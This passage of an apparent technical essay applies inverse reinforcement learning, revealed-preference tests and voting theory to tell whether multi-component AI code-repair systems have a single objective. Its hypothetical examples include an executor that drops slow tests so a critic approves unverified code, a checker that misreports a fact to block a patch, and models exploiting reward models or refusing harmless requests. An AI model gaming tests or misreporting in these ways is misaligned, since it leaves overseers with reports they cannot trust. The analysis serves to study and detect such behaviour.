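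| Maximum rounds | Correct code returned | Inferred value of correct over wrong code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 3 | 71% | 0.90 |
| No limit | 75% | 1.10 |

A literal reading implies that the one-round system is indifferent to whether its code works. But all three systems have the same components and differ only in one number in the controller. We could instead keep the reward fixed and attribute the difference to β, which would mean that the one-round system has the objective of producing correct code but is bad at achieving it. I think that's the better description, but only because we know about the limit, since the percentages are compatible with both descriptions.

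### A reward function and a decision procedure

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a theorem that formalizes this problem. They describe an agent by a pair (p, R), where R is its reward function and p is its decision procedure, which maps a reward function to a policy and includes any biases and mistakes the agent has. (They call p a "planner", but it covers everything between the reward and the behavior, unlike a planner component.) Even if we know an agent's policy π perfectly, we learn only that p(R) = π.

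The theorem states that for every policy and every reward function, some decision procedure turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line: let p ignore the reward and always return π. No behavior can therefore rule out any reward function unless we assume something about p. Armstrong and Mindermann give three pairs that fit any policy whatsoever:

| Decision procedure | Reward function |
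|---|---|
| Take the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for what the agent in fact does in each situation, 0 for anything else |
| Take the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for what the agent in fact does, 0 for anything else |
| Follow a fixed habit and ignore rewards | 0 everywhere |

Every sensible pairing of an objective with a way of pursuing it has an opposite that fits the same behavior. If a repair system has the objective of fixing bugs and is good at it, its behavior also fits a system that has the objective of leaving bugs in place and systematically does the reverse of what would achieve this.

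The natural response is to prefer the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the pair, and argued that this doesn't help:

1. Applying p to R yields the policy, and this is a short operation. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Each pair in the table can be built from the policy by another short operation, such as "return this policy whatever the reward". These pairs are therefore close to the simplest possible.
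3. Putting a minus sign in front of both p and R is short too, so a sensible pair and its opposite are about equally simple.
4. A sensible pair has to contain more than the policy, such as the strength of each of the agent's biases. It is therefore probably more complicated than the pairs in the table.

The last step is a conjecture. The paper supports it by pointing out that people from different cultures disagree about which behavior is rational, and even one person's judgment can vary between occasions. The other steps depend on the programming language. A language could be designed to give the sensible pair the shortest program of all, and there is no generally accepted definition of a reasonable language.

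Unlike the ambiguities above, this one may remain even if we watch the agent in more environments. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Amin and Singh, who showed that if an agent is optimal, observing it under all possible transition probabilities resolves the ambiguity that remains after accounting for rescaling. But a sensible pair and its opposite give the same policy in every environment.

People infer preferences all the time and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann didn't conclude that the task is hopeless. To agree, people must share assumptions that don't come from observation, which the paper calls normative assumptions. Researchers have also tried to learn the decision procedure from data. According to Skalse and Abate, Shah and colleagues learned the decision procedure and the reward in separate steps in 2019 and reported serious practical difficulties.

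The opposite pairs always predict the same behavior, so either one can forecast what an unchanged system will do. The choice between them matters when someone changes the decision procedure and leaves the reward alone. Suppose a developer installs a more capable executor. The system should now fix more bugs if its objective was to fix them, but leave more in place if its objective was to leave them and it was bad at this. We can run that experiment, but interpreting it requires assuming that the new executor is better at pursuing the same objective and doesn't bring one of its own.

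### A system that drops slow tests

Suppose 30 of a repair system's last 100 jobs involved a test that takes several minutes to run. Each time, the executor dropped the slow test, and the critic approved the repair based on a report that listed only the tests that had run. The system's objective may be to make the reported tests pass. Or it may be to fix the bug, with an executor that saves time and a critic that would object if it had the missing results. Or the executor may have a habit of dropping anything slow.

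An IRL algorithm that assumes errors are random will favor the first explanation. It treats the most frequent choice as the best one, and the system dropped the slow test whenever there was one. The observer has to model the critic's ignorance to reach the second explanation. A post co-written by the researcher Owain Evans likewise describes IRL as inferring both the preferences and the beliefs that led to an agent's actions.

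Now the developer has the controller run the dropped tests separately and send the results to the critic. For repairs that fail a dropped test, the forecasts are as follows:

| Explanation | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the reported tests to pass | Drops the test, critic approves | The same |
| Wants the bug fixed, critic can't see dropped tests | Drops the test, critic approves | Critic rejects, executor corrects the code |
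| Executor drops slow tests out of habit | Drops the test, critic approves | Critic rejects, executor doesn't respond, rounds run out |

We can tell the second explanation from the other two by looking at the returned code. To tell the first from the third, we need the log, which would contain approvals under one explanation and repeated rejections under the other. Repairs that pass the dropped tests don't help, because all three explanations predict approval.

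The result could still mislead us if the critic overlooks the new results at the bottom of a long report. A system whose objective is to fix the bug would then look like one whose objective is only to produce a clean report. It would be sensible to test the critic alone first, by giving it faulty repairs with the same kind of report and checking whether it rejects them.

### How much the code, prompts and logs settle

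We usually can't inspect a person's decision procedure, but we can read much of a repair system's. The controller's code contains the round limit, and the logs record which messages each component received. From the logs, we could have learned that the instruction about the function was lost and that the critic never received the results of the slow tests. Because part of p is now known, we can rule out a large share of the explanations that Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows.

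The remaining part lies inside the model calls. We can tell from a log that the critic lacked information, but not what it would have done with it. The critic's prompt may well instruct it to approve a repair only if the bug is fixed. But this is evidence of an objective only if we assume that the model follows its prompt, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. That assumption is often good, but Ozer and Nti's experiments with wrong tests showed that it sometimes fails.

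Access to a model's parameters doesn't automatically help either. It lets us compute what the model will do with any input, but the theorem holds even if the observer knows the policy perfectly. The parameters would help only if we could tell which internal processes represent the model's objective and which carry it out.

Code is useful mainly because it lets developers run experiments. A developer can rerun the same bug report with the lost message restored, the limit raised or the critic replaced, which nobody can do with a person. But someone still has to decide whether such a change affects the system's information or its objective. Restoring the results of a test seems to change its information. Adding a sentence to the prompt about what takes priority, as Ozer and Nti did, could change either.

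### Recovering the rewards behind language models

Much of the work on IRL and language models uses human data to build a reward for training. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes writing text as a decision process in which the state is the text so far and the action is the next word fragment. Each action just adds a fragment to the text, so the transitions are simple and known, and only the reward is missing. For an executor in a larger system, the transitions also involve tools and other components, so they are less simple and less stable.

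Other researchers apply IRL to the finished model, to recover what its training rewarded. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, compared a language model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a separate reward model scores the answers. They assumed that training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. For an answer y to a prompt x, this gives

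R(x, y) = β × [ln(probability after training) − ln(probability before training)] + a constant for each prompt.

An answer that became twice as likely has a reward 0.69 × β higher than one whose probability stayed the same. Computing the constant would require a sum over all possible answers, so Beigi and colleagues trained a network on a task in which the constant cancels out. The network received one answer from the trained model and four from the original model, and was trained to give the trained model's answer the highest score.

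Beigi and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-7B with five known reward models. The recovered and real rewards had a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.89, and both scored the same answer higher in 84% to 88% of pairs. They then trained the original model again, using the recovered reward. GPT-4 preferred this model's answers to those of the first trained model 46% to 49% of the time, where 50% would mean the two were indistinguishable.

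They also split the recovered reward into features and looked for those that were unusually strong in answers that exploited the reward model, for example through padding or needless refusals. A score based on these features ranked an exploitative answer above a normal one 86% to 91% of the time. Training against the features cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%. The method needs roughly 100 to 500 labeled examples of the bad behavior, so someone must have already identified that behavior.

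These are good results for recovering a training reward, but they are weaker evidence about what a model will do in unfamiliar situations. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that several reward functions can produce the same policy, and they aim only to find one that explains the change in behavior. Reproducing the behavior didn't require a separate reward function, since a method that trained directly on the same kind of comparison reached a win rate of 49.6%, compared with 48.1% for the recovered reward.

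*Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) builds on an IRL view of training that it traces to Joselowitz and colleagues, among others. The researchers asked models what a speaker would say about something like a friend's cake, which the speaker had privately rated from one to five stars. The models chose among eight phrases, such as "not amazing". The researchers then estimated how much weight each model's choices gave to being informative, being kind and appearing to have a certain balance of the two. On held-out answers, the estimated weights had an average squared error of 0.03, versus 0.06 for randomly chosen weights. Prompts to be informative or kind shifted the weights in the expected directions.

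The held-out answers came from the same combinations of models, prompts and framings as the rest, so they did not test the weights in new situations. The weights also depend on an assumed decision procedure, in which a speaker imagines how a listener will interpret each phrase and then chooses with some random noise. Under a different procedure, the same answers could yield different weights.

Both studies cover several language models but infer each one's rewards separately, so neither tests whether several models working together have one objective. We could apply the method of Beigi and colleagues to a simple repair loop by comparing the code that the whole system returns with the code its executor writes alone. With fresh attempts and no round limit, the loop multiplies the probability of each version by the critic's chance of accepting it. If we set β to 1, the recovered reward is therefore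 the logarithm of that chance, plus a constant. For the critic that accepts 90% of correct versions and 30% of wrong ones, the reward for correct code is ln 3 = 1.10 higher than for wrong code, the same figure as in the table of round limits. This reward depends on the critic's acceptance rates, so a developer who installed a different critic would have to measure it again.

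## Revealed preference: testing choices for one objective, several or none

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that a system has an objective and tries to infer it. Revealed preference theory, which the economist Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938, first tests whether any objective could have produced the system's choices. Nobody can observe a shopper's utility function, but a shopper who buys one basket of goods when another was affordable reveals a preference for the basket they bought. Purchases at different prices give many such comparisons, which may contradict each other.

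*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) points out that the observer is more active here than in ordinary IRL, because the observer changes the prices and watches the response. A developer can easily do this with a repair system by having the controller charge credits for each test run or review and cap the total.

### A budget for test runs and reviews

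In this invented example, a repair system has 12 credits to spend on test runs and reviews. The executor's objective counts only runs, the critic's counts only reviews, and the controller divides the credits between them.

When a run costs 1 credit and a review costs 2, the controller gives the executor a quarter of the 12-credit budget. The executor buys 3 runs and the critic buys 4.5 reviews, where quantities are averages over many jobs. When a run costs 2 credits and a review costs 1, the executor gets three quarters of the budget and buys 4.5 runs, while the critic buys 3 reviews. This controller gives the larger share to whichever component faces the higher price. A simpler controller would always give each component half.

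| How the controller divides the budget | Prices of a run and a review | Runs and reviews bought | Cost of the other purchase at these prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter to the executor | 1 and 2 | 3 and 4.5 | 10.5 |
| Three quarters to the executor | 2 and 1 | 4.5 and 3 | 10.5 |
| Half to each | 1 and 2 | 6 and 3 | 15 |
| Half to each | 2 and 1 | 3 and 6 | 15 |

With the changing shares, no single utility function fits the system's choices, provided that more runs and more reviews are always better. At the first prices, the system bought 3 runs and 4.5 reviews. It could have bought 4.5 runs and 3 reviews for 10.5 credits and spent the remaining 1.5 on more of either, so a utility function that fits must rank the actual purchase strictly higher. At the second prices, the system bought 4.5 runs and 3 reviews, and the same reasoning requires the opposite ranking. Each component's choices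 are still consistent, since the executor always buys as many runs as it can and the critic as many reviews.

With equal shares, the contradiction disappears, because the system's budget would never have covered its other purchase. One utility function that fits is the number of runs multiplied by the number of reviews. A system that maximizes this product spends half its budget on each, whatever the prices. Neither component has this objective or gives any weight to what the other buys, but together they act like a single agent that prefers a balance of both. Whether this system has a single objective therefore depends on one rule in the controller.

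The result also depends on where we draw the system's boundary. Suppose we count the controller's division of the budget as part of the environment, and each component can buy only its own kind of item. At the first prices, the system can then get at most 3 runs and 4.5 reviews, which is what it buys. No objective fit the system's choices under the original boundary, but every utility function that increases with runs and reviews now does, so the choices can't identify a single objective.

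### Afriat's theorem

With more than two purchases, a system may reveal that it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, even though no two purchases contradict each other directly. Votes among components can produce similar cycles. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out such contradictions. Suppose a chain of purchases leads from A to B, and the system could have afforded the next purchase in the chain each time it bought something. GARP then requires that, when the system bought B, A cost at least as much as B.

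The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that this condition is all we need to check. A set of purchases can come from a consumer who maximizes a continuous, increasing utility function if and only if it contains no cycle of revealed preferences that includes a strict one (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024, *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*).

The theorem also leads to a calculation. For each situation k, let pₖ be the prices and qₖ the purchase. We look for a number Uₖ, the utility of that purchase, and a positive number λₖ, the value of one more credit in that situation. These have to satisfy

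Uₛ − Uₖ ≤ λₖ × pₖ · (qₛ − qₖ) for every pair of situations s and k,

where the dot means multiplying each quantity by its price and adding up the results. In words, purchase s can be better than purchase k only by as much as its extra cost in situation k is worth.

In the example with changing shares, the purchase the system didn't make costs 1.5 credits less each time than the one it made. The inequalities therefore require U₂ − U₁ ≤ −1.5λ₁ and U₁ − U₂ ≤ −1.5λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −1.5(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when λ₁ and λ₂ are positive. With equal shares, the other purchase costs 3 credits more each time, so the sum is 0 ≤ 3(λ₁ + λ₂), and the inequalities have many solutions.

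For N situations, there are about N² inequalities and 2N unknowns. They form a linear program, a standard kind of problem that computers solve quickly. Any solution gives us a utility function that fits:

U(q) = the smallest of Uₖ + λₖ × pₖ · (q − qₖ) over all situations k.

This function is concave, meaning that each additional unit adds no more utility than the one before. So if any increasing utility function fits a finite set of purchases, a concave one fits too, and we can't learn from such data that a system's real utility function has some other shape. As in IRL, many functions fit the same behavior, including any rescaling of this one that preserves the ranking of purchases.

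The requirement that more is better excludes constant utility functions, which would fit any set of purchases. But many repair systems stop as soon as the critic approves and leave part of their budget unspent. To test such a system, we could treat saved credits as another good it can buy.

### How much a consistent record tells us

A few purchases are a weak test. Suppose a system in the example divides its 12 credits between runs and reviews at random, with every division equally likely. It contradicts itself only if it spends less than a third of the budget on runs when runs are cheap and less than a third on reviews when reviews are cheap. The chance of this is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, so a system with no objective would pass about 89% of the time.

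Adding more situations makes the test harder to pass, and so does choosing the prices well. If prices barely change while the budget doubles, for instance, the larger budget can buy everything the smaller one could and more, so a contradiction is almost impossible. Krishnamurthy describes an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts the prices to make a system without a utility function less likely to pass.

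Even a genuine pass may support only vague predictions. The theorem tells us which purchases in a new situation would be consistent with the old ones. If runs and reviews now both cost 1 credit, the system with equal shares can stay consistent on a budget of 9 only by buying between 3 and 6 runs and spending the rest on reviews. On a budget of 12, we can exclude only purchases made up entirely of runs or entirely of reviews. Maximizing the product of runs and reviews gives exact predictions, 4.5 of each on the first budget and 6 of each on the second, but we chose that function from among all those that fit.

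The test is also strict, since one inconsistent choice among a thousand is enough to fail it. This matters for language models, which can give different answers to the same prompt. Economists therefore measure how close a record comes to being consistent. The Houtman–Maks index is the largest share of purchases that are consistent with each other. It is one half for the system with changing shares. The Afriat index is the fraction to which we have to shrink the budgets in our comparisons to remove the contradiction. For the same system it is 10.5/12 = 0.875, so we could explain its purchases with a single objective if we allowed it to waste an eighth of its budget.

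Failing the test doesn't prove that a system has no objective, because the system may be hiding it. Krishnamurthy shows how a radar that maximizes a known utility function can change its responses slightly so that they barely pass the test, which makes its objective harder to identify. In simulations, the radar hid its utility function quite well with only a small loss of performance.

### Several objectives with changing weights

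Economists have long faced the same problem with households that we face with repair systems. The traditional "unitary" approach treats a household as one decision-maker with one utility function. In 1988, Pierre-André Chiappori proposed a "collective" model, in which members have their own preferences and bargain with each other. The model assumes only that the result is Pareto efficient, whatever the bargaining process, meaning no other affordable purchase would make one member better off without making another worse off.

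Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen (2007), in *The revealed preference approach to collective consumption behavior*, express this as a weighted sum. In situation t, a household with two members chooses the affordable purchase that maximizes

μ₁ₜ × U₁ + μ₂ₜ × U₂.

U₁ and U₂ are the members' utility functions, which stay the same. The weights μ₁ₜ and μ₂ₜ represent the members' bargaining power and can differ from one situation to the next.

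If the weights never change, the weighted sum is a single utility function, and the household behaves like one agent. In the example with runs and reviews, let the executor's utility be the logarithm of the number of runs, and the critic's the logarithm of the number of reviews. With equal weights, the system spends half its budget on each at any prices. With weights of 1/4 for the executor and 3/4 for the critic, it buys 3 runs and 4.5 reviews, and reversing the weights gives the other purchase. Two constant objectives and a controller that changes their weights can therefore explain the system's purchases without a single objective.

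A model this flexible may be able to explain anything, so we need to know what would count against it. *The collective model of household consumption* (Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen, 2005) gives an example, with three goods, of purchases that no two-person household could make efficiently. In a repair system, the goods could be test runs, reviews and web searches.

| Prices of the three goods | Amounts bought | Cost of this purchase | Cost of the other two purchases together |
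|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 2, 1 | 8, 2, 1 | 45 | 43 |
| 2, 1, 5 | 2, 1, 8 | 45 | 43 |
| 1, 5, 2 | 1, 8, 2 | 45 | 43 |

We can see why this is impossible in four steps:

1. In the first situation, the household could have bought both of the other purchases together and had 2 units of money left.
2. If each member liked one of those other purchases at least as much as the first, buying both would have given each of them everything in the purchase they liked, and the remaining money would have made them better off still. The first purchase would then be inefficient.
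3. So at least one member must like the first purchase best of the three. The same is true of the second and third purchases.
4. Three purchases would each have to be somebody's favorite, but two members can have only two favorites between them.

The argument assumes that neither member's consumption harms the other. This may be false for a repair system if the results of many test runs leave no room for the bug report in the critic's prompt.

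Cherchye and colleagues proved that a two-person household can fail the collective test only if there are at least three goods and three situations. With two goods, we can always suppose one member consumes all of the first and the other all of the second. With two situations, we can suppose one member consumes everything in the first and the other everything in the second. Runs and reviews are only two goods, so the purchases pass the test whatever the numbers are.

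The same two constructions work for larger groups. A system with a planner, an executor and a critic can't fail the test unless there are at least four goods and four situations, so it would pass on the purchases in the table. Each additional component makes the collective explanation harder to reject and less informative.

Data on real households raise the same concern. Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen (2010), in *Collective Household Consumption Behavior*, applied both models to a long-running survey of Russian households. The unitary model didn't fit the couples' purchases very well, but the general collective model did. They acknowledge that the general model may be too permissive for the data to reject, so they also tried three stricter versions, including one in which only one person at a time consumes each good and nobody cares what the other consumes. Most couples' purchases were consistent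 with these too. Adding information about who consumed what made the tests considerably more powerful.

That information is scarce for households, but a controller's log contains all of it. If each component cares only about its own purchases, we can apply Afriat's test to each one separately. An executor that buys both runs and searches could then fail the test even if the whole system's totals pass. In the example with runs and reviews, the log wouldn't help, because each component buys only one kind of item, and spending a budget on a single good is always consistent.

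### Detecting coordination among radars and drones

Engineers have adapted the collective test to groups of machines. In *Identifying Coordination in a Cognitive Radar Network*, Snow, Krishnamurthy and Sadler (2022) imagine an aircraft trying to detect whether the radars tracking it are working together. The test treats the aircraft's maneuvers as prices, because they affect how difficult the radars' measurements are, and the radars' signal power as purchases. The paper defines coordination as dividing the radars' limited total power to maximize a weighted sum of their utilities.

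The aircraft can measure the total power and part of what each radar emits, but not how the rest is divided among them. The test searches for a division that would make every radar's choices consistent. The test is a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some unknowns must be 0 or 1. These unknowns record whether a radar's share in one situation is revealed to be preferred to its share in another. The constraints make the shares add up to the observed total and exclude contradictory cycles of preference. If a solution exists, the aircraft can construct a utility function for each radar.

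Snow and colleagues simulated three radars over ten time steps, with two kinds of signal power. The aircraft observed between 10% and 100% of each radar's power. When the radars coordinated, the data passed the test. When every radar's power was a random number, 5 of 100 datasets passed. Without these partial observations, the program could always have assigned each kind of power to a different radar, and every dataset would have passed.

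Random choices are easy to distinguish from coordination. A more important comparison is with radars that each pursue their own utility efficiently without any contact. If each makes the best use of a fixed power supply, their choices maximize some weighted sum of their utilities, so they pass the test too. The test detects consistent, efficient behavior, which is common among coordinated groups but doesn't require coordination. If a repair system passes, we learn that its components could each have a stable objective and that they don't waste the shared budget, but not that they share an objective or take account of one another.

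In *Multi-Agent Inverse RL for Identifying Pareto-Efficient Coordination*, Snow and Krishnamurthy (2025) reverse the roles, with a radar testing whether a group of drones is coordinating. The drones have their own flight objectives and a shared aim of staying hard to track. Because the radar can observe each drone's maneuvers, the test no longer needs the 0-or-1 unknowns and becomes a linear program made up of Afriat's inequalities for each drone.

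The definition of coordination requires the weights to stay the same in all situations, which would give the whole group one objective. But the inequalities don't enforce this, because they test each drone separately. For example, the executor and the critic with changing shares each satisfy their own inequalities, although no single utility function fits their combined purchases.

To test for constant weights, which we can absorb into the utility functions, we could require all components to have the same λ in each situation, so that an extra credit is worth the same whichever component receives it. The executor's inequalities require λ₁ to be at least twice λ₂, and the critic's require λ₂ to be at least twice λ₁, so the system correctly fails. This stricter test is still a linear program, and it tests what we want to know, whether one objective fits the whole group.

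### Allowing for noise

Radar measurements are never exact, so a perfectly coordinated group could fail the test because of measurement errors. To account for this, Snow and Krishnamurthy calculate the smallest amount by which they would have to relax the inequalities for the data to pass. Then they simulate how large a violation measurement errors alone could cause. If measurement errors are too unlikely to cause a violation as large as the one they calculated, they conclude that the group isn't coordinating. The user sets the threshold for "too unlikely", say at 5%, and the method is guaranteed to wrongly reject a coordinated group no more often than that.

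In simulations with three drones and ten time steps, the method detected coordinated drones at every noise level tested. As the noise increased, drones that moved at random became harder to distinguish from coordinated ones. This is expected, since a test that allows for larger errors also accepts larger contradictions.

They also developed a way to estimate the drones' utility functions that protects against the worst plausible errors in the data. To measure its error, they compared the best choices under the estimated functions with the best choices under the real ones. With a noise variance of 1, the average error fell from 6.0 with the simpler method to 5.1, and the worst-case error from 6.5 to 5.7. These errors are still large in a simulation where the whole budget buys at most ten units of anything. The method can therefore predict the drones' next choices poorly even if it detects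 consistent behavior well.

The log of a repair system contains every purchase, so the measurements are exact. The noise is in the choices, since the same executor may buy five runs today and six tomorrow. We could estimate this variation by repeating each job many times at the same prices, and then use a similar method. But the guarantee, like the inferences of IRL, depends on the right model of the noise.

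### Tests on language models

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) applied the same ideas to a single language model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They had it divide budgets between two options at changing prices, in decisions about risk, time, sharing with others and food. By Afriat's standard, its choices were largely consistent, and more consistent than those of human participants. But the consistency depended on how they worded the budget problem, so here too the description of the system has to include the wording.

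In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave many models pairs of outcomes described in text, instead of budgets, and asked which outcome they preferred. They then fitted a utility function that allows for some randomness in the answers. Larger models gave more coherent answers, with fewer cycles, and a utility function fitted their choices better. They concluded that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

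Critics doubt that the answers reveal stable preferences. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that the preferences models express in surveys can change substantially with question format. If a model picks whichever option comes first, averaging its answers over both orders makes it look indifferent between the two outcomes, but its behavior fits the rule "choose the first option" just as well. The averaged answers can be free of contradictions even when the individual answers have little to do with the outcomes.

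Choosing between described outcomes is also different from producing them. When asked, a model may consistently rate correct code above code that merely passes the tests, but still write the latter as an executor. The choices a repair system makes with its own budget during real jobs are more informative.

These studies test one model at a time, and their results don't carry over to a team. Even if a planner, an executor and a critic all use the same highly consistent model, the controller may change how much influence each of them has. To test the team, a developer would have to vary the prices of at least four kinds of work, such as test runs, reviews, searches and new drafts, and record both the totals and each component's purchases. If each component passes but the totals fail, the cause may be how the controller divides the budget. To check, the developer could fix the shares, repeat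 the jobs at the same prices and see whether the contradictions disappear.

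## Votes and vetoes between components

A controller that shifts budget between components can keep the whole system from having a single objective, even when each component has a stable one. The same can happen when components judge finished work and the controller combines their verdicts. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) describes many rules for combining verdicts. Agents may each cast one vote, rank all the answers, distribute up to 25 points among them or list those they approve of. Other rules require agreement from 66% or all of the agents, or leave the choice to a judge.

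If the whole system has an objective, it must rank possible results consistently, so that if it ranks A above B and B above C, it also ranks A above C. Whether a system does this depends on the rule for combining its components' votes and vetoes as well as on the components themselves.

### Three critics and three drafts

Suppose three critics rank three drafts of a repair.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
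|---|---|---|---|
| Critic 1 | A | B | C |
| Critic 2 | B | C | A |
| Critic 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose critic 1 ranks three drafts A, B, C from best to worst, critic 2 ranks them B, C, A, and critic 3 ranks them C, A, B. Each ranking is consistent, but if the critics vote on two drafts at a time, the majority's preferences run in a circle. Critics 1 and 3 prefer A to B, critics 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and critics 2 and 3 prefer C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this paradox in 1785, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014).

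A typical controller would compare two drafts and then compare the winner with the third. If it starts with A and B, A wins and then loses to C. If it starts with B and C, the final winner is A, and if it starts with A and C, the final winner is B. The system always returns the draft left out of the first comparison. No utility function over drafts predicts this, but the device description "return the draft that comes last" predicts it perfectly. In a loop that produces one draft at a time, the newest draft comes last, so the system would seem to favor new drafts even though no critic judges drafts by their newness.

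Gustafsson (2022) describes how someone with circular preferences can lose money by trading in a circle. Suppose our system holds draft A and pays one credit for each replacement. The majority votes to replace A with C, then C with B, then B with A. The system is back to its original draft with three fewer credits, and it will continue until the budget or the rounds run out.

If the critics ranked three drafts at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings would produce a circle, or about 6%. Real critics agree more often than random ones, so circles are rarer. But even a single critic may lack a consistent ordering, because it can contradict itself. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four language models compare summaries of 30 documents in pairs, with eight summaries per document. When the models judged coherence, 0.8% to 4.1% of all triples of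 summaries formed a circle, compared with 25% for random choices. Between 33% and 50% of the documents had at least one circle, a much higher share because eight summaries make 56 triples.

The order of the drafts within a prompt also affects the verdict. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested panels of models from four open-weight families, including Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. In 55.4% of pairs, the verdict reversed when the two answers swapped places. Newer models may do better, and a controller can ask each critic in both orders and count only the verdicts that stay the same. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) points out that a majority may also be temporary, because agents may go on refining their answers after a vote.

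### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this problem isn't limited to majority voting. He considered rules that turn the members' rankings into a ranking for the group, and showed that with three or more alternatives, no rule meets all of these conditions:

1. The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
2. The result is always an ordering, possibly with ties, and never a circle.
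3. If every member ranks A above B, so does the group.
4. No member is a dictator, someone whose strict preferences always become the group's.
5. The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how the members rank A and B.

Livson and Prokopenko (2025) showed in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* that if we give up only the second condition, the remaining ones lead to a cycle through all the alternatives, which leaves no information about which one is best.

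Many repair systems do not meet the fourth condition, because one critic makes the final decision and is therefore a dictator in Arrow's sense. If that critic's ranking is consistent, the system's ranking is too, and the theorem does not rule out ascribing a single objective to the system.

Other systems give up the fifth condition by awarding points for each rank. Suppose three of five critics rank the drafts A-B-C and two rank them B-C-A, with two points for first place and one for second. B then beats A by 7 points to 6. Without C, A would beat B by three votes to two. An objective inferred from choices between A and B would therefore predict the wrong winner once the controller adds C, even though no critic ranks C first.

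Controllers can also average numerical scores, which always gives an ordering. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) explains that Arrow assumed rankings with no way to compare the strength of different members' preferences, and that the economist Amartya Sen showed that allowing such comparisons makes more rules possible. But a score of 8 then has to mean the same thing from every critic. If a developer replaces a critic with one that has the same ranking but gives more extreme scores, the new critic's preferences will count for more, and the system's ordering may change.

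The first condition may also be unnecessary. If three critics each have an ideal length for a patch and prefer drafts closer to that length, their majority votes can't form a cycle. An observer who knows that the critics differ only in their ideal lengths can safely ascribe an ordering to the group.

### The discursive dilemma

Critics often judge several connected questions about one draft. Suppose three checkers should approve a patch only if it compiles and addresses the bug.

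| | It compiles | It addresses the bug | Approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Checker 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Checker 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Even when each checker is consistent, their majority votes can accept two premises and reject the conclusion that follows from them. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had noticed it in courts, where three judges may have to decide whether a contract was valid and whether the defendant broke it.

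The system approves the patch if a controller counts the votes on each premise and draws the conclusion itself, but rejects it if the controller counts the final verdicts. We can't tell which will happen from the objective "approve patches that compile and address the bug", because that depends on which votes the controller counts.

In this example, the controller could run the compiler. If the patch compiles and checker 3 receives this result, it will approve the patch, and both ways of counting will give the same answer. The dilemma is harder to avoid when no program can settle the questions, such as whether a patch removes the underlying cause and whether it will be easy to maintain.

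List and Pettit proved that no procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group judgments if it accepts every consistent set of individual judgments, treats all members alike and applies the same rule to every proposition. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, found an exception when the checkers can be lined up so that, on every question, all those who answer yes stand on one side and all those who answer no on the other. The majority then always agrees with the checker in the middle, so its judgments are as consistent as that checker's. Such a line exists if the checkers differ only in how strict they are, but not for the checkers in the table.

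Contradictions can also build up over time. List and Pettit describe a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defense, and then has to decide in September whether to cut other spending. Similarly, a majority of checkers may vote in the first round to keep a function's inputs unchanged, and a different majority may vote in the second round to add an option that needs a new input. If the controller only counts votes, nothing ensures that the third round respects both decisions.

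### Group agents and strategic votes

List and Pettit apply Dennett's test of prediction to groups, and conclude from the dilemma that a group can pass the test only if its procedures keep its judgments consistent, even if this means overruling most of its members. When the controller counts votes on the premises, the system approves a patch that two of its three checkers would reject. We can predict this by treating the system as something that draws conclusions from its own judgments, but not by asking how most of its components would judge the patch.

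The opposing view is that group agency is only a way of speaking, because the members and the rule that combines their votes explain everything the group does. Moen, in *Redundant Group Agency*, accepts the test of prediction but argues that groups often fail it. Suppose checker 2 cares mainly about stopping the patch. If it knows that the controller counts votes on each premise, it can vote that the patch doesn't compile, even though it believes the patch does. The majority now denies that the patch compiles, and the system rejects it. If we treated the system as a rational agent with the checkers' evidence, we would expect it to get this simple fact right. To predict the error, we have to look at the individual checkers' incentives.

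This objection applies only to components that have information about how the controller counts their answers and a goal that depends on the result. A checker whose prompt contains a single factual question has no reason to misreport. A developer could test for strategic answers by describing the voting rule to the checkers in some runs and not in others. If their answers about whether the code compiles change, treating the components separately predicts the system's behavior better than treating the system as a single agent.

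### A planner and a critic with vetoes

Suppose the controller replaces the current draft only if neither the planner nor the critic objects. Draft P follows the plan closely, and draft T has more tests. The planner scores P at 3 and T at 1, while the critic scores P at 1 and T at 3. The planner therefore blocks any change from P to T, and the critic blocks any change from T to P, so the system keeps whichever draft it already has.

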